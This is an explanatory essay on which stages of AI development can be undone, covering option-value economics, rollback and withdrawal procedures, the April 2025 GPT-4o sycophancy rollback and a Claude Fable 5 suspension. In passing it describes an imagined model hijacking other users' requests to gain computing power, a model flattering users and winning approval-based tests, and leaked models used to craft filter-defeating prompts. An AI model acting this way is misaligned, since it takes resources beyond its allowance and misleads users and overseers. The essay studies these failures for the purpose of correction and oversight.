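# Which stages of AI development can be undone, and which cannot

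## What it means to undo a stage of AI development

The reversibility of a step in AI development describes how fully, how quickly and at what cost the step can be undone, and who has the power to undo it. Steps vary widely in this respect. In April 2025, OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT within days of a faulty update. A company that has published a model for anyone to download cannot withdraw it, because other people have copies. Researchers disagree over whether anyone can fully undo the training of a dangerous model, even if the model never leaves the company that made it.

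### The stages, and what exists after each

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Each weight is the strength of a connection between the model's artificial neurons, and during training an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so whether a stage of development can be undone depends in large part on who has the file.

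The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes six stages of AI development, from data collection to monitoring the finished product. To assess what can be undone, it helps to divide the process slightly differently, starting a new stage whenever something new is created.

Pretraining produces the file of model weights. The developer trains the model on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has a broad range of abilities but is not yet much use as an assistant. Along the way, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, which they can go back to if later training goes badly. The weights can also be stolen, even before release. *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a security guide from the American research institute RAND, lists model theft among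 the threats to the training environment. The risk lasts for as long as the weights exist.

Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the process. OpenAI takes a base model, trains it on good answers written by people or existing models, then has it write its own answers, scores them, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples to change its behaviour. Developers also begin adding safeguards during post-training, meaning the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from giving dangerous help. Post-training produces a second file, and developers can keep the base model. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in just under a year, each with new post-training, so a single model in service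 can have several earlier versions.

Before release, the developer tests the candidate model. OpenAI, for example, runs it through sets of test questions, has experienced staff spend time with it, checks it for dangerous uses, and then tries it on a small number of real users, so the last test is already a small release. A company can also deploy the model internally, for its own staff to use, before a public release or instead of one. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that to get the full value of a capable model, the company needs to build it into a system with other software around it. Internal deployment leaves behind that working system and whatever it has produced, including code, research results, and decisions that staff based on its answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* singles out internal systems as an area where the public and policymakers know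 especially little.

In a hosted release, the model runs on machines that the developer or its cloud partners control, and users get answers but never the weights. The developer can replace the model with an earlier version (a rollback) or end access to it altogether (a withdrawal). It also has milder tools, which *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists as monitoring use, limiting its rate, detecting odd activity, cutting off a user, updating safeguards and investigating abuse. The host can do none of these things to a copy that someone has downloaded.

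Such copies come with an open-weight release, in which the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and modify. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls these releases "one-directional" because a company can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer with open models of its own, wrote the framework together, so this description is unlikely to reflect a bias towards closed models.

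Hosted and open-weight release can happen within days of each other. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot opened hosted access to its model Kimi K3 at the announcement and published the weights eleven days later. Moonshot could still have withdrawn the model during those eleven days, but afterwards it could only close its own service. Moonshot recommends a cluster of at least 64 AI chips for running K3, so a small hospital may have the weights but be unable to use them. This hardware requirement slows the spread of the model's effects but does not recall any copies.

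Retirement, the last stage, can involve several different acts. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes a range from taking the model off the market, through cutting power to the machines that host it, to destroying its data and systems. If the developer has only taken the model off the market, the model still exists in storage and can be released again. If the developer has destroyed every copy, it can restore the model only by training it again. None of these acts affects copies that others hold.

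### Files, access, effects and knowledge

When people say that a company "undid" a release, they may mean that it took the release off the internet or that it ended everyone's access to it. Microsoft did both when it pulled its chatbot Tay 16 hours after launch because of its toxic output. Tay ran on Microsoft's machines, so pulling it ended everyone's access at once. If a company puts a document on its website by mistake, it can delete the page in a minute, but anyone who has saved the document can still read it, copy it and post it somewhere else.

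A hosted model is like the app, and an open-weight model is like the document. But even removing Tay did not undo everything, and distinguishing four things helps show what was left.

Undoing a stage of AI development can involve the model's files, access to the model, or the effects it has already caused. The files are the weights and all copies of them. To undo a step here, a developer deletes every copy it created or restores the version it replaced. Access is the practical ability to run the model or get answers from it, which a developer can end while keeping the files. Effects include a fraud that someone carried out with the model's help, or a program that now contains code it wrote. Some effects cannot be undone, such as people having read Tay's posts.

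Users also learn what the model can do, and rivals learn that such a model is possible. A rival can even train its own model on the first model's answers, a technique called distillation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers have made highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples, and distillation can spread advanced abilities even when the original developer keeps its weights private.

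Residual harm is the harm that remains after someone has reversed a step as far as possible. For a hosted model, it lies mostly in effects and knowledge, so even a quick withdrawal can leave considerable harm.

Planners of nuclear waste repositories make a similar distinction. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Reversibility of Decisions and Retrievability of Radioactive Waste* treats reversing a decision and retrieving the waste as separate concepts. A government may cancel a repository while barrels of waste remain deep in the rock. Whether anyone can get them out depends partly on the repository's design, and national programmes consider at the design stage how much easier to make retrieval. Model weights are harder to retrieve than barrels in one respect, because copies of them can exist in many places at once.

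### Four measures of reversibility

Few steps are simply reversible or irreversible. Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, criticized the literature on decisions for defining both words poorly, and proposed a scale that runs from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with irreversibility as the absolute end. Where a step falls depends on how long its impacts last, how much it costs to revoke, and whether anything can substitute for what is lost. These three variables apply to AI with small changes and one addition.

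Completeness is how much of the earlier state comes back. Verbruggen's point about substitutes applies, because people may want the identical thing back or only something that does the same job. Rolling back to a checkpoint restores the identical weights. If a developer destroys a model and trains a new one to replace it, the new model provides the same service at best, and a user who valued the old model for itself has still lost it.

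The time it takes to undo a stage should be counted from the mistake itself, not from when somebody decides to act. David Collingridge, who wrote about the control of technology in the 1980s, defined an easily corrected decision as one where people can discover the mistake quickly and cheaply, and can remove its costs quickly and at little expense (quoted in Croy, 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*). Discovering the mistake may well take longer than correcting it. O'Brien and colleagues expect some dangers to show up only after release, when users find uses for a model, or connect it to tools, that no test had covered. Collingridge's better-known worry is about this delay. As Genus and Stirling recount it in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, people can control a technology early on, when they know too little about its harms to justify doing so,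 and by the time the harms are plain, control has become "costly and slow".

Undoing a stage can also harm people who rely on the model. Tay and Galactica, a model that Meta pulled after three days, weren't available long enough for people to come to depend on them. But when a model is built into many other products, shutting it down can break those products, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries this could lead to deaths.

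Verbruggen's three variables leave out who has the power to reverse a step, which may matter most for AI. O'Brien and colleagues restrict their toolkit to models whose developer still controls access. Tse and colleagues observe that the developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but the correction works only where other people choose to adopt it. A step can also be reversible for one party and permanent for another. For example, a developer may be able to bring back a model it has retired, but a user cannot. ICRPaedia's *Reversibility* (2019), a glossary entry from radiation protection, distinguishes the ability to reverse a decision from the act of overturning it. A company that can withdraw a model may still decline to, because its customers would go to a competitor.

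A step is a point of no return if no one can restore the earlier state by any means. Each use of the term has to specify what it applies to. For example, publishing a model's weights is a point of no return for that model once others have copied them. Whether society as a whole passes such a point is a separate question that requires different evidence.

The table below shows whether anyone can undo each stage in each of the four respects. "Yes" means that someone can, "no" that nobody can, and "partly" that the answer depends on circumstances or that something remains afterward. The marks are provisional and apply only if nobody has stolen a copy of the weights. They show only how completely a stage can be undone, so a "yes" may still be slow or expensive.

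| Stage | What exists afterwards | Files | Access | Effects | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | A base model and its checkpoints | yes | yes | disputed | no |
| Post-training | A finished model, in a second file | yes | yes | disputed | no |
| Internal testing and use | A working system inside the company, and its output | yes | yes | disputed | no |
| Hosted release | A public service, with people who rely on it | yes | yes | partly | no |
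| Open-weight release | Public copies | no | no | partly | no |
| Retirement | A file in storage, or none | partly | partly | partly | no |

The rows before release match because one company still holds everything. They include a dispute because, although an ordinary model has done very little outside the company by then, some researchers think a dangerous enough one could cause lasting harm during training or testing. Theft at any stage would turn "yes" into "no" for files and access, since the developer cannot delete the thief's copy or stop the thief from running it. For retirement, the marks show whether the developer can bring the model back, which depends on whether it kept the weights. Knowledge is a "no" throughout because a company cannot unlearn what it has learned, though it can keep it secret for a while.

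If testers, auditors and security staff are too few to examine every step equally hard, there is a case for examining the irreversible steps hardest. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that because open-weight releases are irreversible, everything a developer does beforehand matters more. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers drawing up their list of risks to consider, among other factors, whether the damage would be difficult or impossible to reverse.

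Croy gives a reason to hesitate before basing a whole policy on whether a stage can be undone. Keeping decisions correctable costs money, and nobody can say how much to spend without some idea of how frequent and how severe the mistakes will be. A hosted model can also do a lot of harm before anyone withdraws it. It is therefore unclear whether scarce scrutiny should go to the steps that nobody can undo.

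## Why a choice that cannot be undone calls for more caution

The case for taking extra care over irreversible steps comes mostly from economics. An irreversible step takes away the chance to change course in response to what people learn later. Economists call the value of keeping that chance "option value".

### Option value in forests and factories

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) introduced the idea for decisions about wild land. A government can develop land now or later, but it does not yet know how valuable the untouched land will turn out to be. For example, suppose a dam in a valley would bring a net benefit of 1 in the first period. In the second period, it is equally likely to bring a gain of 6 or, if the valley turns out to have been precious, a loss of 4, which averages to a gain of 1. A planner who works with averages values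 building now at 1 + 1 = 2 and building later at 1, and so builds now.

But if the uncertainty clears up before the second period, a government that waited can build in the good case and refuse in the bad one. Waiting is therefore worth half of 6, or 3, which is more than building now is worth. The option value is 2, the amount by which the planner who used averages undervalued waiting. This result doesn't depend on anyone disliking risk. The planner undervalued waiting because they ignored that a later decision could use later information.

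An irreversible act can still be the right one. If the dam's first-period benefit were 3 instead of 1, building at once would be worth 4 and waiting would still be worth 3. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) remind their critics that Arrow and Fisher made this point themselves. On this account, irreversibility reduces an act's benefits, and the decision-maker then weighs the reduced benefits against the costs as usual.

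Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached the same result in the same year, using the example of a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to companies in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. Suppose a factory costs 900 to build and can't be resold. It earns 100 this year, and from next year it will earn either 150 or 50 every year, with equal chances. At an interest rate of 10 percent, its expected earnings are worth 1,100 today, so building now yields an expected profit of 200. A company that waits a year will know how much the factory will earn. If it will earn 150 a year, it is worth 1,650 and the profit is 750. If it will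 earn 50, the company doesn't build and loses nothing. Waiting therefore yields an expected profit of 375 next year, which is worth 341 today. This is more than 200, so the company should wait even though building now is profitable.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, showed that the theories behind the forest and factory examples have equivalent formulas. In both, waiting has value only because the decision-maker learns something by doing so. The OECD lists uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more as the three ingredients of this value. Even a completely irreversible step loses no option value if nothing anyone could learn in time would change the decision.

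The result does not always hold outside these simple all-or-nothing cases. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that it holds more widely than economists had recognised, but can fail when people strongly prefer to keep their consumption steady over time.

### A two-period model of AI adoption

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, applies this reasoning to AI in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). In his model, a single planner chooses how widely society uses AI in each of two periods. The adoption rate x runs from 0 (nobody uses it) to 1 (full adoption). Each unit of adoption brings a benefit b per period. If the AI is harmful, each unit also does damage d, which is larger than b. The planner initially believes that the AI is harmful with probability μ, and multiplies everything in the second period by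 a discount factor δ because later benefits count for slightly less.

How the planner finds out about harm matters most. In Gans's main version, the planner can discover harm only through use. If the AI is harmful, the planner discovers this after the first period with probability x, the first-period adoption rate, so the planner learns nothing if nobody uses the AI and learns the truth for certain if everybody does. If half of society has used the AI and no harm has appeared, a planner who began at μ = 0.2 lowers the estimate to about 0.11.

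Let b = 1, d = 5 and δ = 0.9. Without learning, the planner would adopt only if b exceeded μd, which means μ would have to be below 0.2.

Now suppose that adoption is reversible, so that the planner can stop using a harmful AI in the second period. Full adoption brings an expected b − μd in the first period. After that the planner knows the truth. With probability 1 − μ the AI is harmless and society carries on, and otherwise society gives it up and gets zero. The total is:

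b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b

This is positive whenever μ is below (1 + δ)b/(d + δb), or 1.9/5.9, about 0.32. Partial adoption never does better than the best of all or nothing in this case. (The January 2024 draft prints d − δb in the denominator, which would put the threshold at 0.46, but the payoffs in the draft give d + δb. Its formulas for the irreversible case contain similar slips.)

The threshold has risen from 0.2 to 0.32 because first use now also tests whether the AI is safe. At μ = 0.3, the planner expects to lose 0.5 in the first period but gain 0.63 in the second, by continuing if the AI proves safe and stopping if it doesn't.

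If adoption is irreversible, the planner can expand it in the second period but can't reduce it. A harmful AI that the planner has discovered will keep doing damage at the first-period rate. The chance that the AI is harmful is μ, the chance of discovering this is x, and society is then stuck with an amount x, each unit of which costs d − b. The planner must therefore subtract:

δμx²(d − b)

Because x appears squared, the first small amount of adoption costs very little in lost freedom and the last amount costs a lot. Setting the slope of the payoff to zero gives the best first-period adoption:

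x = 1/2 + (b − μd)/(2δμ(d − b))

Full adoption is now best only if μ is at most b/((1 + δ)d − δb), which is 1/8.6, or about 0.12. Above that, the best adoption rate falls gradually to about 0.41 at μ = 0.23, then drops abruptly to zero, because a smaller experiment would provide too little information to justify the expected loss.

When μ = 0.2, the expected benefit and the expected damage in the first period cancel out, leaving only the value of what the planner learns. With reversible adoption the payoff is 0.72x, so full adoption is best and is worth 0.72. With irreversible adoption the payoff is 0.72x(1 − x), so adopting halfway is best and is worth 0.18. Going straight to full adoption would be worth nothing, because the planner would have no decision left to make after learning the truth.

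The difference between 0.72 and 0.18 is the most the planner should give up to make adoption reversible. This addresses Croy's worry that nobody can say how much to spend on keeping decisions correctable, though only for someone willing to put numbers on the risk. Reversibility is worth most when the planner is seriously unsure whether to adopt the AI. It is worth 0.54 at μ = 0.2, but 0.36 at μ = 0.1 and 0.13 at μ = 0.3. At μ = 0.4 it is worth nothing, since the planner would stay away from the AI whether or not adoption could be undone.

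Reducing the damage can partly substitute for being able to reverse adoption. If d were 3 instead of 5, full adoption would be right at μ = 0.2 even if nobody could reverse it. Gans mentions spending on cyber-security, social security and tools against misinformation, and points out that a planner who invests heavily in limiting harm has less need to learn how to avoid it.

### Learning by use and learning by waiting

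Gans was replying to Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, two economists at MIT who had reached a more cautious conclusion. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to be a disaster, each sector that has switched has some chance of being unable to switch back. Their example is language models in secondary schools, which may be impossible to remove even after it becomes clear that they harm learning.

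In this model, the planner learns just from time passing. Suppose the planner starts out believing there is a 20 percent chance that a disaster is coming, and that a disaster, if one is coming, has a 10 percent chance of arriving each year. After ten years without one, the planner's estimate falls to about 8 percent, whether every sector has adopted the technology or none has. Adopting early teaches the planner nothing more, and it increases the number of sectors that could get stuck. The best path is therefore to adopt slowly at first and speed up once the planner is fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

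Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster improvement in a technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly when the possible damage is large. A more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. And if the benefits will grow for a long time, a short delay gives up only a small part of them.

To compare the two approaches, Gans puts this kind of learning into his own model and calls it "lab learning". Tests now discover a real harm with a fixed probability λ, however many people use the AI. At μ = 0.2, the payoff from irreversible adoption then has the same form whichever way the planner learns:

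0.72 × s × (1 − x)

Here s is the chance of discovering a real harm in time, and 1 − x is the share of society that has not yet committed and can still act on the discovery. If discovery comes only from use, s equals x, so the planner has to commit part of society to learn anything, and the best share to commit is half. If discovery comes from tests, s equals λ, which doesn't depend on adoption. More adoption then only reduces the share of society that can act on a discovery, so the best choice is to wait. Gans disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman about irreversible adoption because they make different assumptions about whether discovery depends on use.

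The table shows the best first-period adoption for several starting beliefs, with the value of that choice in parentheses. In the last column, tests find a real harm half the time (λ = 0.5). A zero with a positive value means the planner should wait, then adopt in the second period if the tests find no harm.

| Probability of harm (μ) | Reversible, learning by use | Irreversible, learning by use | Irreversible, learning by tests |
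|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1 (1.31) | 1 (0.95) | 1 (0.95) |
| 0.15 | 1 (1.02) | 0.73 (0.51) | 0 (0.50) |
| 0.20 | 1 (0.72) | 0.50 (0.18) | 0 (0.36) |
| 0.30 | 1 (0.13) | 0 (0) | 0 (0.09) |
| 0.40 | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |

At μ = 0.15, a planner who learns by use should adopt the AI almost three quarters of the way, while one who learns by tests should not adopt it yet. The two planners agree on how dangerous the AI is and how hard it would be to remove.

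In practice, people learn about harms from tests and from use at the same time. If the two reveal harms independently, then at μ = 0.2 waiting completely is best only when tests catch at least half of all real harms. If tests catch a quarter, adopting at a third of the full level is best.

Economists had much the same argument about developing wilderness forty years ago. Critics of Arrow and Fisher pointed out that sometimes only development can produce the missing information. Fisher and Hanemann agreed that this strengthens the case for some development, but said it matters how often this happens and how much development it takes. Somebody has to drill to find out whether there is oil off the Californian coast, but a few exploratory wells are enough. Biologists can study a forest for medicinal plants without anyone cutting it down.

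Developers can test for some dangers of AI before release, such as whether a model will help with a particular kind of attack, but they can't observe in a laboratory how millions of people will change their habits around it. Gans gives the example of a social media algorithm whose short-term effects look harmless but which alters behaviour more broadly once it is in use. Acemoglu and Lensman admit that they chose their assumption mostly for simplicity, but argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses before a technology has spread everywhere.

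Fisher and Hanemann's question about how much development it takes may be the more useful one for AI, because a small, well-observed trial can recover most of the value that irreversibility takes away. Gans assumes that a rollout to a tenth of society has only a one in ten chance of exposing a real harm. If the chance were instead nine in ten, because the harm is common and someone is looking for it, then at μ = 0.2 even irreversible adoption would be worth at least 0.72 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.58. That is four fifths of what full reversibility would give.

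In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) base a regulatory scheme on trials of this kind. A regulator first decides whether an algorithm may go straight to the public or must go through a limited experiment, then uses the experiment's results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Tewari (2026) makes a similar case to companies that buy AI. However, he is an investor, and his model leaves out competition.

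A developer can host a model for a small group of users, as OpenAI does before a full release, but it can't restrict published weights to a small group. It can, however, host the model first and publish the weights later, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. We can't tell from the theoretical models whether eleven days of hosted access was enough, because that depends on which harms Moonshot was looking for and how quickly they would have appeared.

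### Caution can be hard to undo as well

Waiting doesn't always keep other choices open, as it did in the examples so far. In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, Pindyck (1998) finds two irreversibilities that affect when to impose rules to reduce pollution. Pollution can do permanent damage, which is a reason to impose a rule early. But a coal plant that has installed expensive filters can't get its money back if the pollution turns out to be harmless, which is a reason to wait.

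The second effect can be large. In Pindyck's simplest model, the harm from each unit of pollution fluctuates unpredictably, and a policy that ends emissions has a cost that can't be recovered. With an interest rate of 4 percent, no trend in the harm and yearly fluctuations of about 20 percent, the government should wait until the harm is twice as large as an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits would require. When the costs of a policy and the damage from pollution are both at least partly irreversible, we can't tell from theory alone which consideration outweighs the other. Pindyck cites a result by Charles Kolstad that uncertainty may then either raise or lower the right amount of pollution today.

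Caution about AI delays its benefits. Gans accounts for this loss, as do Acemoglu and Lensman, but neither paper accounts for the possibility that caution will last longer than anybody intended. In Gans's model, a planner who waits can adopt fully in the next period without any added penalty. A real pause might drive away investors and engineers, or create a rule that stays in force after the reason for it is gone. Gans cites a study by Galasso and Luo in which patents on medical implants fell by 35 percent after a possible extension of product liability law. If a pause had an even chance of becoming permanent, the value of waiting for tests at μ = 0.2 would fall from 0.36 to 0.18, which is no more than the value of adopting halfway and learning by use.

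This objection seems weaker for some kinds of caution than for others. A company that holds back a finished set of weights for three months may lose customers or prestige, but it can still publish them afterward. A law that bans a whole line of research for ten years carries much more of the risk that Pindyck describes. His argument is a reason to prefer forms of caution that are easy to reverse.

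The legal scholar Cass Sunstein raises the more basic problem that almost anything can count as irreversible. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, points out that time only runs forward, so every loss is in some sense permanent. An afternoon spent in a queue never comes back, and neither does the year in which a patient might have had a better diagnosis. If regulators had to avoid every irreversible loss, they could neither act nor do nothing. Sunstein, in *Paralyzing Principle*, makes this complaint about precaution in general. Because there are risks on all sides, a rule that forbids every risky step also forbids inaction.

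Sunstein distinguishes two meanings of "irreversible". A step may be irreversible because it removes flexibility that could be useful later, which is a loss of option value, or because it destroys something unique, such as a species, that no amount of money or effort could replace. The models above deal only with flexibility, so a calculation of option value doesn't address the objection that releasing an AI model might end a way of life.

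In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein recommends that when regulators don't know how large or how likely an irreversible harm is, they should buy an "option" to prevent it later, much as an investor pays for the right to buy a share. How much they should pay depends on the case. The worry that everything is irreversible loses much of its force once we ask how much flexibility a step removes and whether anybody is likely to want it back. An afternoon spent in a queue, for example, is gone for ever, but nothing anyone learns next year will give them a reason to want it back.

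### Rivals, catastrophes and late warnings

Gans's planner decides for everybody, but in practice several companies and governments decide separately, and if one waits, the others may go ahead anyway. One objection in Marginal Revolution's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), a blog reply to Acemoglu and Lensman, is that they leave out rival nations. A developer that holds its model back preserves very little of society's freedom to choose if a competitor will publish an equally capable one next month regardless. It may preserve a good deal if the competitor is only considering publication, or would wait if others did. The one-planner models don't distinguish between these cases.

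Acemoglu and Lensman find that competing companies within one economy can adopt a dangerous technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. With the numbers used above, a company that paid for just a fifth of the harm would at worst break even, so it would have no financial reason to hold back at any level of risk. They suggest taxes that differ between sectors or, where these are impractical, a ban on use in the most dangerous sectors until the risk looks small enough.

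Buhai (2025), in *Real Option AI*, models how an AI company might time its releases. The company can make a cheap, reversible "patch", such as a round of fine-tuning or a price change, or a costly "pivot" to a new base model, which is harder to reverse. It waits while its technical position and reputation stay within a certain range, and makes one of these changes when they reach the edge of that range. The result is quiet periods, many small updates and an occasional large one, which is the pattern Buhai sees in the industry. This fits option value well, since the company sets a higher threshold for the change that is harder to reverse.

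However, the company in the model is protecting its own value and considers only its own cost of reversal. In Buhai's model, the company also controls how often it publishes performance and safety results, and he predicts that it will publish them less often just before a major release. If he is right, outsiders will have the least information when they most need it. He suggests ways to check this against companies' release notes and evaluation reports. The model offers an explanation of how companies seem to behave, but its predictions still need testing.

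Very large harms raise a different problem. In Gans's model, "reversible" means that society can stop using the AI in the second period, not that it can undo the damage from the first. This distinction hardly matters when d is 5, but if d were 1,000, the planner should refuse even reversible adoption unless the probability of harm were below about 0.2 percent. If the harm kills the people who would have learned from it, nobody is left to reverse the decision. Acemoglu and Lensman note that their way of adding up damages and benefits may not hold for existential risk, and they cite the economist Charles Jones. In Jones's model, AI speeds up growth but has a small chance of causing human extinction, and whether to use it depends heavily on how averse people are to risk. Sunstein doesn't think option value covers catastrophes, so *Irreversible and Catastrophic* has a separate principle for them,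 with precautions aimed at the worst case.

Finally, the harm may be discovered too late. Gans assumes that full adoption of a harmful AI always reveals the harm by the end of the first period, in time for the planner to act. That was roughly true of OpenAI's faulty GPT-4o update, but it would not be true of a harm that builds up over years or appears only once people depend on the model. At μ = 0.2, full reversible adoption is worth 0.72 multiplied by the chance of discovering the harm in time. If that chance is one half, adoption is worth 0.36. If the harm is always discovered too late, adoption is worth nothing, as it would be if the planner could not withdraw the AI.

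## Rolling back or withdrawing a model the developer hosts

A developer can take a hosted model out of service quickly once it decides to. In April 2025, OpenAI needed about a day to replace the faulty version of GPT-4o. In June 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, cut off access to its newest model less than five hours after the US government ordered it to. These figures don't include the time it took to find the problem, and neither company could undo what people had already done with its model's answers.

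### The steps of a rollback

To run a model for the public, a developer loads copies of its weights onto many servers, and routing software sends each user's request to one of them. An update replaces these weights with new ones. If the developer has kept the old weights, it can roll back the update by loading them again, without any new training.

Someone has to detect the fault first. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers keep testing a model after release, scan requests and answers automatically, and follow user complaints, outside researchers and the news. Staff then sort real incidents from false alarms and pass the serious ones to someone with the authority to act.

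The decision will be slow if nobody has settled in advance who makes it. O'Brien and colleagues mention the Andon cord, which lets any worker on a Toyota production line stop it. They also recommend automatic triggers where a person would be too slow. For example, a filter should block a pathogen design before the user receives it, because no later correction can take the design back.

Next, the developer redirects requests to the old version. If the new version has taken over the old one's servers, the developer has to reload the old version onto them in stages, because it will fail under the load if it receives all the traffic before it has enough servers. Finally, staff check that the fault has gone and that nothing else has broken, since customers may have started to rely on a feature that the old version lacks.

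O'Brien and colleagues separate containment, which stops an incident from spreading, from remediation, which removes its cause. A rollback mostly provides containment, and gives the developer time to work out what went wrong in training. Suppose a user has designed a dangerous pathogen with a model's help. Disabling the account may contain the incident if the user has kept the design private. If the design is already circulating, containment has failed, though the developer can still stop other users from doing the same.

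### Five kinds of correction

A developer doesn't always have to replace the whole model. O'Brien and colleagues list five kinds of "deployment correction", shown below with the people who are worse off under each.

| Correction | Examples | Who loses what |
|---|---|---|
| User restrictions | Block certain people or groups, or admit only an approved list | Excluded users lose the model |
| Frequency limits | Cap prompts per hour, or the number of users or applications | Users keep the model but get less of it |
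| Capability or feature restrictions | Filter answers, shorten the text the model can handle at once, stop users from fine-tuning it | Users lose some functions |
| Use-case restrictions | Ban high-stakes applications, or cut the model off from tools such as web browsing | Some customers lose it for some purposes |
| Shutdown | Remove the model from the market, cut its power, destroy it, or bar its return until an independent review | Everyone loses the model |

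A rollback combines removal of the current version with a fallback to an older one.

O'Brien and colleagues invent three incidents to show how a developer might choose. In one, a company raises its hourly limit on prompts, which makes it practical to run AI agents for long periods, and somebody uses the agents to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers such as emergency services. A frequency limit works here because the danger came from the volume of use.

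In another scenario, people use a leaked rival model to write prompts that defeat a hosted model's filters. The host considers limiting access to approved customers, but decides that attackers could break into those customers' accounts, and removes the model entirely. Narrow corrections, such as limiting access, depend on how well the developer can tell approved users from attackers.

In the last incident, a model starts hijacking other users' requests overnight to get more computing power. The share of answers that users mark as unsatisfactory passes 3 percent, which automatically suspends access for most customers. The security team still sees the fault among customers who have access, and the chief executive is asleep, so the team's leader shuts the model down without waiting for permission. The company also refuses to bring back an earlier model until it knows whether that one behaves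 the same way. These cases are imagined, so they illustrate the tools but don't show whether they work. The last precaution does matter in practice, because a rollback helps only if the older version lacks the fault.

### The GPT-4o update, day by day

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished on Friday. Its staff spent the next two days watching early use and user feedback, and by Sunday they could tell that something was wrong. The model had become sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please users. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

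Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the written instructions that a model receives before each conversation. This change reduced much of the harm quickly because it didn't require changing the model's weights. On Monday, April 28, the company started a full rollback, which took around 24 hours. OpenAI says it needed the time to keep the service stable and avoid creating new problems.

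The faulty version was therefore in general use for about four days, and for roughly half that time OpenAI hadn't concluded that it was faulty. An instant rollback would have shortened this period by one day. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), the company was reporting 500 million weekly users at the time, so even one day of use involved a great many conversations.

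OpenAI had run its usual tests on the update before release. Results on its sets of test questions, known as offline evaluations, were generally good, but none of the sets required for a launch measured sycophancy. Some of its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but the company hadn't made their work part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, but a flattering model endangers people who mean no harm.

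The small group of users who tried the update in OpenAI's A/B test also seemed to like it, judging by how their ratings and behaviour compared with everyone else's. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, though they didn't name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI gave the good results more weight than the testers' doubts and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

There was reason to distrust the A/B test results, because the test relied on the same kind of feedback that the update had added to the model's training, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI notes that these ratings can favour agreeable answers, and believes that the update's changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A model that had learned to win approval could be expected to do well on the test whether or not its answers were good.

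This weakens the case for using small trials to limit irreversible harm. The A/B test was such a trial, and its participants probably encountered the fault, but nobody had asked the question that would have revealed it. OpenAI hadn't announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle, so users may not have known that the model's new behavior was worth reporting.

After the rollback, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would block a launch over behaviour problems even when A/B tests looked good. It also proposed an optional early testing phase for users who want to give direct feedback.

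A developer can instead correct a fault with further training, but that may introduce others. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to make its answers shorter and less flattering. Infobae reports that the new version made more factual errors than the October 7 version on all six of OpenAI's measures, though still fewer than the August model. Its score on a set of difficult health questions fell from 27.2 to 22.8 out of 100. Going back to the October 7 version would presumably restore the accuracy, but also some of the flattery.

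### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using the model. The order was an export control, a rule that restricts foreigners' access to sensitive technology. It also covered Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, which Anthropic had given only to selected cybersecurity partners. The order applied to foreigners inside the United States too, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

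The government asked for a restriction on certain users, but Anthropic shut off access for everyone worldwide. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. A client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises companies to consider whether they need internal controls to establish the nationality of AI users.

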